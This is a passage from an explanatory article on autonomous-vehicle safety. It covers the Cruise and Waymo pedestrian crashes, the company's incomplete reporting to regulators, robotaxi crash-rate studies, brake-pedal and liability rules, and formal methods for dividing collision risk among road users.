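The software had classified the collision as a side impact. It worked out the point of impact from its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. It had stopped tracking the woman reliably two seconds before the impact and last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before it. After that, it detected only that something occupied the road ahead. This made the car brake, but the car's body hid much of the space in front of the bumper from the lidar, so the software miscalculated her position.

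According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent also blamed an error in determining the car's location. Together these mistakes led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Her body then held the car back until a front wheel spun. The software treated the spin as a problem with the car's movement and slowed the car to a halt. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

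Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Noticing a body going under the wheels does not take the sustained vigilance that the operator in Tempe needed. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and his argument is hard to rebut for this part of the crash.

He would also have made the car wait for a remote assistant before moving. Cruise had reason to avoid such stops because San Francisco had complained for months about its cars blocking streets and emergency vehicles. But a stopped car delays traffic for perhaps a minute, and after the car hits an unidentified object, its software cannot verify that the space underneath is clear.

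### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company met officials on 3 October. What those officials learned varied:

- San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the full video and discussed the dragging.
- The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says that Cruise did not disclose it. Cruise had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and did not describe what it showed.
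- NHTSA reportedly received the full video but did not see all of it in the meeting. Cruise's written reports, one day and ten days after the crash, left the dragging out.
- Journalists saw a version that ended at the moment of impact.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise acknowledges that the department cited the company's failure to disclose the dragging. On 2 November Cruise told NHTSA about the dragging in a third report and recalled 950 cars. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and later laid off 24 per cent of its staff. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also investigated.

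California's utilities commission, which regulates paid rides, began proceedings requiring Cruise to show why it should not be penalized. In its filing on the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise (2024) mentions a settlement offer it made on 5 January. Later that year NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise over the company's failure to report the crash fully. General Motors has since closed Cruise.

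Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Koopman also examines safety engineering, which was outside the law firm's brief. He advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise as favourably as possible, since Cruise commissioned them while trying to win back its permits. He thinks Cruise's lack of candour probably did more than the crash to shut down the service. If so, the shutdown was a stronger warning to companies about reporting than about when a car should move after a collision.

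### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica and turned left into 24th Street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

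This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report on the crash, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which relies on video from the school and the car. In NHTSA's earlier description, she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Either way, a tall vehicle hid her until she was almost in the car's path.

The crash happened in a part of the school zone with a 25 mph (40 km/h) limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph (24 km/h) limit. The car may have kept to both limits, because an acceleration of only about 1 m/s² would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in the few metres between the end of the slower zone and the point where it must have begun to respond. If so, it was lawfully speeding up past a line of stopped cars outside a school at drop-off time.

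### Would a human have hit her harder?

Five days later, Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact (Education Week, 2026). It also said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h), according to its peer-reviewed model. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no impact speed.

The human in that comparison is a computer model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Waymo (2022) introduced it to compare its software with human drivers. In slides about the model, Victor (2021) explains that Waymo fitted it to the response times of unimpaired drivers who had their eyes on the road. Response time is measured from the moment events depart from what a driver would expect, such as when a child appears from behind an SUV. The model estimates how long an attentive driver would take to respond, and a simulation then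 applies the brakes after that delay to calculate the car's speed on impact.

This comparison is demanding in one respect, because real drivers glance at mirrors, phones and their children. Many would have reacted later than the model and hit the girl at a higher speed.

The result also depends heavily on the reaction time. If the car and the simulated driver both braked at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, the difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from the driver starting about a quarter of a second later. A driver 0.15 seconds quicker than the simulated one would have hit her at about 10 mph (16 km/h), and one 0.15 seconds slower would have hit her at 17 mph, without slowing. People's reaction times vary by more than that, so a range of speeds would have been more informative than a single figure.

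The more serious objection is that the comparison tests who brakes sooner, not who drives more carefully. A human who hits the pedestrian at 14 mph after braking must have been going at about the Waymo's speed before braking. On the same rough assumptions, a Waymo approaching at 15 mph would have stopped just before reaching her. At 10 mph, even a driver who reacted as slowly as the one in the model would have stopped in time.

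A careful driver might have slowed that much, since other children and a crossing guard were nearby and the queue of cars was an obvious place for a child to get out. However, the limit was 25 mph, and many law-abiding parents probably drive along that street at 17 mph or more. Crawling past every parked or queuing car would hold up traffic all day, but a school drop-off is short, and it is one of the few times when a driver can predict that a child will run out.

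### A model that can slow down in advance

In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor to NIEON called the Reference Driver, or ReD. NIEON mainly estimates when a person would react. Waymo (2026) says that ReD also simulates how a driver revises their expectations, copes with uncertainty about other people and chooses between braking, swerving or both. ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids it early. The argument about the Santa Monica crash depends on how such a driver would have acted, but Waymo does not apply ReD to that crash in its announcement.

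*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats people as constantly predicting what will happen next and acting to keep surprises small. In the 2025 preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, the simulated driver judges an approaching object partly by how quickly it grows in view, and gathers evidence over time before acting. The researchers tested the model in three quite different scenarios.

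Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo, which will use the model to grade its own cars. Outsiders can check the code, which Waymo has released for research. A harder problem is that the researchers designed the model to reproduce what human drivers do, including how likely they are to crash. Waymo presents it as a "careful, competent" driver, almost the same words as the British safety standard. But if most people drive past schools too fast, an accurate model will too, and somebody still has to decide how much more care to expect.

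### The federal investigations

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into the software involved, which was running in an estimated 3,067 cars. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It will also examine how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to speed limits and what it does after an impact. These questions are better than Waymo's comparison because they cover the car's speed before the girl appeared.

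By early November the agency had announced no result. The NTSB has published no findings since its preliminary ones of 3 March and has yet to determine a probable cause. Federal records showed one earlier case of a Waymo making contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

The way Waymo's cars behave around school buses has led to a separate investigation. The company recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they could pass a stopped bus with its red lights flashing. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the software fix had worked, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in all the affected cars. The company says it has received no citations since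 March.

### Waymo's crash rate

Two collisions cannot show whether robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles (437 million km) through June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, published an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026.

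| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | To June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |
| Waymo's pedestrian crashes | 7, all with injuries | 1 |
| Waymo's cyclist crashes | 9, all with injuries | 3 |

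Both analyses count crashes regardless of fault and leave out motorways. Their rates differ because the researchers handled a mismatch in crash reporting in opposite ways. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police, or a third of those with injuries.

Waymo bases the human crash rate on injury crashes in police records, and raises it to allow for the 32 per cent that nobody reports. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

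IIHS instead narrowed the robotaxi data to crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that 22 per cent qualified. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, a rate per mile 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers decided each case by majority or discussion and counted doubtful cases against the robotaxis.

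Two very different methods found nearly the same reduction in injuries, which is good evidence that the reduction is real. The evidence is weaker for pedestrians and cyclists. The IIHS study included only one pedestrian crash, so its result is consistent with anything from 97 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers to 69 per cent more. It found a slightly higher rate of cyclist crashes than for human drivers, but there were far too few crashes to tell whether the difference was real. Waymo's larger dataset has 7 pedestrian injury crashes, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, and 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65. Those gaps are too large to be explained by chance, but they depend on Waymo's own benchmark.

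Injuries fell overall partly because there were fewer people to injure, since nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. The empty cars cannot explain the pedestrian figures, because pedestrians are outside the car.

If false activation often made Waymos brake for nothing, other drivers should hit them from behind more often. There is no sign of such an increase. IIHS found 40 per cent fewer two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, though with only 13 cases the difference could just about be chance.

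The human benchmark also has limits. Streetsblog NYC (2026) calls the average human driver far too low a bar, and Britain's draft standard also sets a higher one. The IIHS researchers say that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a robotaxi "safe". CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) argues that the fair comparison is with newer cars, many of which have AEB. It also reports that Waymo has had two further studies accepted for publication that adjust for time of day as well as location.

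Deaths are too rare to draw conclusions about them from the IIHS study. Human drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so it is unremarkable that Waymo had none.

None of this extends to other companies. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that its competitors do not. IIHS counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate without the mileage. IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its miles, and Waymo supports better reporting.

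### What people still decide

Engineers make most of the choices that a driver would otherwise make on the road. At Cruise they decided that the software could accelerate towards a pedestrian it predicted would move away, and that a car could pull over by itself after a collision. At Waymo they decide how fast a car may pass a queue outside a school. They make these choices months or years ahead, for thousands of cars, without knowing who will step into the road.

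Remote assistants can advise the car, but they cannot help in the last second before a crash. Contractors in Arizona connected to the Cruise car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. They did not call an ambulance, and a bystander called 911. After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo assistant in Michigan contacted 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

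Remote assistants can do more when the car has stopped and is waiting for an answer, and then their mistakes matter too. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software prompted a remote assistant about 1,000 miles away to check whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

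Passengers have the least say in when a robotaxi brakes. They may have a button or an app control to end the ride early, but the software usually still controls where the car pulls over and how hard it brakes. Such a button would be little help to a passenger who saw a child running into the road.

### A car without a brake pedal

A passenger could brake directly if the car had a pedal. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135, which covers cars and other light vehicles, currently requires that a foot pedal operate the main brakes. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to apply this requirement only to vehicles with manual driving controls.

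The law firm Crowell summarises the proposal in Mondaq (2026). Cars designed to drive themselves would not need a brake pedal, but an on-board system would have to control the brakes. A system that could only send braking commands from outside the car would not qualify. Warning lights for brake faults would have to be visible from every seat, because there is no driver's seat. NHTSA extended the public comment period to 26 August (NHTSA, 2026).

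One argument for the change is that a brake pedal could be dangerous. A passenger might press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the software. A child who stamped on it in fast traffic would cause the same sudden stop as a false activation, with the same danger to whoever was behind. Passengers are also poorly placed to judge when to brake, because they may have been reading until a moment ago and cannot know whether the software has already started to swerve.

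The argument is weaker once the car has hit something. A passenger who felt the Cruise car run over a woman would have had about seven seconds to stop it from dragging her further. An emergency control that only worked at very low speed, or that kept a stationary car from moving off, would let passengers do this with much less risk of a rear-end crash. The proposal makes the pedal optional and does not prevent companies from fitting such a control.

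The existing limits on stopping distance would still apply. For a car without a pedal, the measurement would start when the software sends the braking command. This is a fair equivalent of measuring from when a driver presses the pedal, but it tests only the brakes and not the decision to use them. In San Francisco the brakes worked, but the command came too late for them to stop the car before it hit the woman.

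On the same day, NHTSA withdrew a plan for a voluntary programme that would have offered robotaxi companies exemptions from some rules if they reported more data and accepted outside assessments. Companies had said the paperwork would outweigh the benefits. The National Safety Council, a charity, had wanted the programme to be compulsory.

### Who can be fined or sued

A driverless car has no driver to ticket, but since 1 July 2026, police officers in California who see one break a traffic law have been able to send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer or operator. According to National Law Review, the DMV considers these notices when it decides on permits. The law that created the notices also requires a way for officers to speak to the company's remote staff, and lets officers have cars moved out of an area within two minutes.

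The school district in Austin, Texas, has recorded 19 violations involving school buses and issued several $300 citations to Waymo, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Even 19 such fines would total only $5,700. A human driver who kept passing school buses would soon stop, to avoid more fines or the loss of their licence. For a company with thousands of cars, the threat of a recall or of losing a permit matters far more than the fines.

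Injured people can sue under ordinary state law, because Congress has passed no special liability rules for self-driving cars. Depending on what went wrong, they could sue the carmaker, the software developer, the fleet operator or a parts supplier. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would require companies to submit a detailed safety case, but it would not create new liability rules or shield compliant companies from lawsuits.

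A robotaxi company cannot argue, as Tesla did in Miami, that the person behind the wheel caused the crash, because there is no driver. Other people can still share the blame. In San Francisco, Cruise's managers emphasised the Nissan driver's role from the first night, and the pedestrian had crossed against the signal, but neither she nor the Nissan's driver had anything to do with the robotaxi dragging her.

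If a driverless robotaxi killed someone, prosecutors would have no operator in the car to charge, as they had in Tempe with Rafaela Vasquez. They could charge a company or one of its employees, but they would have to connect the death to choices that many engineers had made over several years.

Civil courts also have to decide what counts as careless driving by software. Some lawyers have proposed a "reasonable computer driver" standard, modelled on the reasonable person in negligence law. Others favour strict liability, which would make the company pay without proof of carelessness. Under a reasonableness test, companies are likely to offer simulations like Waymo's as evidence that no human could have done better. Opposing lawyers would have good reason to ask how fast the simulated driver was going when the child ran out.

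## How software divides collision risk among road users

A self-driving car overtaking a cyclist can leave a wide gap and move closer to oncoming traffic, or keep to its lane and pass close to the cyclist. Its software determines which it does, and this affects how much of the risk falls on the people in the car and how much on everyone else.

Much of the early research concerned a rarer situation, in which a crash is certain to kill someone and engineers have to decide in advance whom the car should save.

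### Surveys about whom to save

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans, with samples totalling 1,928 people. In the first, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one.

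Participants were much less keen to ride in such a car. In the third survey, they imagined themselves in it with another person, such as a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy it on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In the fourth survey, participants gave equal ratings to the morality of sacrificing a passenger to save ten people and to their comfort with other people's cars doing so, but they were again less willing to buy such a car themselves.

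A law could require every car to minimise deaths, so that nobody could buy one that puts its passengers first. But participants disliked that too, and their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that regulation could increase deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 500 deaths a year, and programming them to sacrifice passengers would prevent five more. If that programming delayed the cars by one year, it would take a century to make up for the 500 deaths they would have prevented in that year.

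The surveys probably exaggerate the effect on sales, because participants had just read about the car killing them and few buyers would think about that in a showroom. The findings also apply less to robotaxis, since a passenger hires the car for one journey and may never learn how its software divides risk.

*The Moral Machine Experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, describes a much larger project, a website that opened in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions about which lives a car should spare, from people in 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which a car could either stay on course or swerve, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

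Visitors most strongly preferred saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an older one's. Visitors only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in Latin America. People in poorer countries and those with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

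Awad and colleagues accept that their sample, despite its millions of answers, is not representative, because visitors to the website chose to take part. Visitors were also asked which outcome they preferred in a particular case, not whether the law should let cars take age into account. Someone might choose to save a child over a pensioner and still not want software to rank people by age.

### Are these dilemmas realistic?

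The surveys adapt the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an observer diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that the problem misdescribes how cars work. The observer makes one choice knowing exactly what each option will cause, whereas a car makes a long series of choices from incomplete sensor data and can only estimate their outcomes.

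The crash in Tempe supports her objection. Uber's software switched between classifying Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it could hardly have taken her age into account. The Moral Machine avoided this difficulty by telling visitors exactly who everyone was and who would die. Its researchers call these assumptions technologically unrealistic, but needed them to keep the study manageable.

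Many people seem to want a car to follow a simple rule in an emergency. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites research in which participants preferred a car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, even if another action might produce a better outcome overall.

One defence of the dilemmas is that even very rare cases need an answer, and that engineers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to think about it. Roff replies that philosophers have not agreed on the right answer, and that engineers cannot train a system to find it until somebody specifies it.

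A car's speed and lane position distribute risk among road users all the time, even when nobody is about to crash. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 km/h saves the car's passengers 18 seconds per kilometre, but gives the car 56 per cent more kinetic energy if it hits someone. Lane position involves a similar trade-off. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 1.6 metres of spare width to divide between a cycle lane on one side and oncoming traffic on the other.

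Companies already make some of these choices explicitly. Waymo's director of product management told Berk (2024), in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, that the company's software takes into account the danger of braking or swerving for small animals such as chipmunks and birds. Braking suddenly could cause the vehicle behind to crash into the car, so the software has to weigh an animal's life against a small risk to people.

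Ordinary driving therefore raises the same moral question as the dilemmas, though the car usually doesn't need to identify anyone. The stakes of each decision are much smaller, but a fleet makes millions of them.

### Germany's rule against ranking lives

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission to draw up rules for self-driving cars. The commission published them in June 2017 in *Automated and Connected Driving*. According to an English summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the rules ban distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

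In 2021 Germany wrote this principle into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act. The government's bill, published as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that:

- aims to prevent and reduce harm;
- gives human life the highest priority when it has to choose between harming different things, such as a person and a parked car;
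- does not weigh people's lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one person or another.

The rule covers driverless vehicles in approved areas. It does not cover AEB in ordinary cars or systems such as Drive Pilot that need a driver.

The bill's explanatory notes base the ban on the constitutional guarantee of human dignity and the right to life. They say no law could settle every dilemma in advance, so the bill sets general limits for programmers.

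A driverless car in Germany may not spare a child because of the child's age, although visitors to the Moral Machine website strongly favoured doing so. The ban also has a practical advantage, because the car does not need to estimate anyone's age, sex or health in the last second before a crash.

The bill does not say whether a car may kill one person to save five, and the commission also left this open. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, a commission member says the commission debated the question at length and concluded that reducing the number of casualties can be justified.

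Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane, even to save a larger number of people on the ground. The commission member distinguishes this from programming a car because the people on the plane are already identifiable, whereas engineers program the car to reduce casualties in general, without knowing who the victims will be.

This distinction is weaker than it looks, because the car still has to apply the program to particular people on the road. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) sets out the opposing argument from human dignity, which forbids treating a person merely as a means. On that view, letting algorithms decide who lives could look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth less. But a rule that counts everyone equally does not imply that any particular person matters less, and it lowers most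 people's risk before they set out.

The bill also does not specify how to treat occupants compared with people outside the car. Under the commission's ninth rule, people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* interprets this as a ban on sacrificing pedestrians to save occupants. That covers a pedestrian on the pavement, but it is less clear whether a cyclist in traffic counts as uninvolved. The rule also concerns sacrificing people, so it offers little help in deciding whether a car may pass a cyclist 20 centimetres closer to save time.

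Even the term "personal characteristics" is not entirely clear. Suppose a car could recognise helmets and had to pass close to one of two cyclists, only one of whom wore a helmet. If its software minimised expected injuries, the car would pass closer to the cyclist with the helmet, penalising that cyclist for taking care. The ban might not prevent this, because a helmet is probably not a personal characteristic in the same sense as age.

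### Scoring risk as probability times harm

Engineers can turn principles like these into a formula. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) define a person's risk as

risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

Harm runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, the greatest possible harm. The planner estimates it mainly from the change in a person's speed during the impact. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

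Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If an 1,800 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind who is travelling at 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 29 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. The planner then converts the change in speed into harm:

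H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The last term depends on where the impact occurs. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians. They measured harm as the probability of a serious injury. They deliberately left out age and other personal characteristics, which fits the German rule but makes the estimates less accurate. The planner would underestimate the danger to an elderly pedestrian, because an impact that bruises a young adult may break an elderly person's hip.

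To choose a path, the planner works through four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates each road user's risk on each one.
2. It sorts the paths by whether they meet certain conditions, including a maximum acceptable risk. It may exceed that maximum only if it has no better option.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost, based on risk, progress towards the destination and comfort. If no path meets the conditions, it considers only risk.
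4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one short time step, then starts again.

The maximum cannot be zero, because a car that accepted no risk at all would never move. Within the limit, the risk part of the cost is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight that somebody has to choose. The terms represent different ideas of fairness:

| Term | What it measures | Its effect on the choice |
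| --- | --- | --- |
| J_B | Average risk across all road users | Favours the lowest total risk |
| J_E | Average difference in risk between pairs of road users | Favours sharing risk equally |
| J_M | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | Favours the person who could be hurt worst |
| J_R | Risk to people who bear some responsibility for it | Reduces how much their risk counts |

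The planner assigns responsibility for breaking traffic rules, for following another vehicle too closely and, to a small extent, for using a heavy motor vehicle. It never discounts anyone's risk completely. The researchers hope that assigning responsibility will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars just because they know the cars will stop. But they acknowledge that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. The planner should probably not discount the safety of the fleeing pedestrian, or of a child who runs into the road.

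### One cyclist, one occupant and two paths

Suppose a car with one occupant is overtaking a cyclist. On path A, it passes close to the cyclist and has a 2 per cent chance of hitting them. A collision would cause harm of 0.8 to the cyclist and 0.1 to the occupant. On path B, it leaves a wider gap, which halves the chance of hitting the cyclist but adds a 2.2 per cent chance of hitting a concrete barrier, with harm of 0.5 to the occupant. These probabilities are far too high for real traffic, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

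| | Path A | Path B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Occupant's risk | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Total risk | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Difference between the two | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A car that minimises total risk, counting everyone equally, takes path A. So does a car that counts only its occupant's risk and ignores the cyclist's, because A is safer for the occupant. A car that protects the worst-off person takes path B, which lowers the highest individual risk from 0.016 to 0.012.

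In Geisslinger's planner, the term meant to protect the worst-off favors neither path because it compares harm instead of risk. The greatest possible harm is 0.8 on both paths, even though a collision with the cyclist is half as likely on path B.

The equality term determines the choice instead. With equal weights and no adjustment for responsibility, average risk plus the difference in risk is 0.023 for path A and 0.014 for path B, so the planner picks B. It would pick A only if average risk had more than ten times the weight of equality.

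Responsibility can also change the result. Suppose the planner considers only total risk and discounts the occupant's share because the occupant is using a heavy vehicle. At a discount of 20 per cent, the two paths tie at 0.0176, and with any larger discount the planner chooses B. If the planner instead halves the weight of the cyclist's risk because the cyclist has broken a traffic rule, the totals become 0.010 for A and 0.016 for B, which strengthens the case for passing close.

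The example also shows a limit to the commission member's argument about unknown victims. Someone who is as often a cyclist as a car occupant has an average risk of 0.009 if every car picks path A, and 0.010 if every car picks B. That person could reasonably prefer A without knowing which position they will be in. But someone who only cycles would face twice the risk under A, and engineers can know in advance that cyclists as a group will be worse off.

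### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, weighting each principle equally. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which did not consider risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they focused on the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

Their planner kept the risk to the car's occupants about as low as the selfish planner did, while considerably reducing the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Risk fell more for people outside the car than it rose for the occupants. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the occupants because a collision would hurt them more.

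When the researchers added up the harm from collisions that occurred in the simulation, the advantage for other road users largely disappeared. They attributed this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of collisions. If the estimates are inaccurate, a planner could appear to distribute risk fairly without making other road users any safer, so the collision results deserve more attention than the calculated risks.

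The simulated road users also did not react to the car, whereas a real cyclist might wobble or brake when a car comes close. Because of this, the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

### The 2026 work on collective risk

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out that two people approaching the same collision may face different risks, because one may suffer a worse injury or know less about what the other will do. For example, a car's software may have exact information about when the car will cut in from another driver's blind spot, while that driver has no warning. The researchers criticise Geisslinger's planner for calculating risk only from the information available to the automated car.

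Their own planner can minimise any one of three measures of risk. The egoistic measure counts only the risk to the automated car, the altruistic measure counts only the risk to other road users, and the collective measure averages the two. The planner balances the chosen risk against keeping to the intended route and speed.

*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of calculating collision risk. The method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles, so that the severity of a collision can depend on which parts of the vehicles meet. A front hitting a side door can then count as worse than a front hitting a rear bumper. The calculation is fast enough to run in a moving car.

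In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective version reduced the average risk score for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent compared with the egoistic version, and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. Subtracting one percentage from the other does not give the overall gain, because they have different starting points. The researchers calculated overall risk separately and found that the collective version did at least as well as the egoistic one.

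The altruistic version, which ignored the people inside the automated car, did worst. It put the car at considerable extra risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective version did.

Taking others into account did not always slow the car down. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. At a T-junction, however, the collective car let another vehicle pass before turning, while the egoistic car turned before that vehicle arrived.

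The researchers chose how uncertain the other drivers were in these tests, because models of what other people expect from a self-driving car are still at an early stage. The tests covered junctions, merging and motorway traffic, so they provide little evidence about pedestrians.

The name "collective" could also suggest more fairness than the method guarantees. Minimising the average of the car's risk and everyone else's is the same as minimising the total, so in the earlier example the car would take path A under the collective version, leaving the cyclist with twice the risk they would face on path B. It would take B only under the altruistic version. The collective approach is clearly better than ignoring the cyclist, but it has no term to prevent one person from bearing a large share of the risk.

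### Mobileye's rules

Software can also follow fixed rules instead of comparing everybody's risk. Mobileye, which supplies driving software to carmakers, calls its approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash, though other people may still cause one. Berk gives the five rules as:

- do not hit someone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
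- do not take the right of way aggressively, but wait for others to give it;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Engineers have to turn each rule into numbers. To avoid hitting the vehicle in front, a car must keep a large enough gap to stop even if that vehicle brakes hard. If both vehicles are travelling at speed v, the minimum gap is roughly

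gap = vt + v²/2b − v²/2a

where t is the time the rear car takes to respond, b is how hard it will brake and a is the hardest the front vehicle might brake. Suppose both are travelling at 80 km/h, the rear car responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², and the front vehicle may brake at 8 m/s². The gap must be about 30 metres. If engineers assume that the front vehicle will brake no harder than 6 m/s², it shrinks to about 19 metres. So the rule also contains a judgement about acceptable risk, in the form of an assumption about how other people will drive.

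The advantage of such rules is that an engineer or a court can check whether the car followed them. After the Santa Monica crash, an investigator could ask how fast the software assumed a child might run out from behind a queue of cars. That assumed speed is easier to discuss in public than the weight on J_E.

The rules do not help much with a choice like the one between paths A and B, because they allow both if both keep the required distances. They also do not cover cases where every way of avoiding one crash causes another, because the fifth rule applies only when the car can avoid the first crash without causing a second.

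Mobileye's chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, told Berk that the company's simulations had no accidents when every driver followed the rules. But real drivers break rules, and pedestrians and cyclists make mistakes. A standard based on who caused the crash does little for someone like the woman a Cruise car hit in San Francisco just after a human driver had thrown her into its path.

### Software trained end to end

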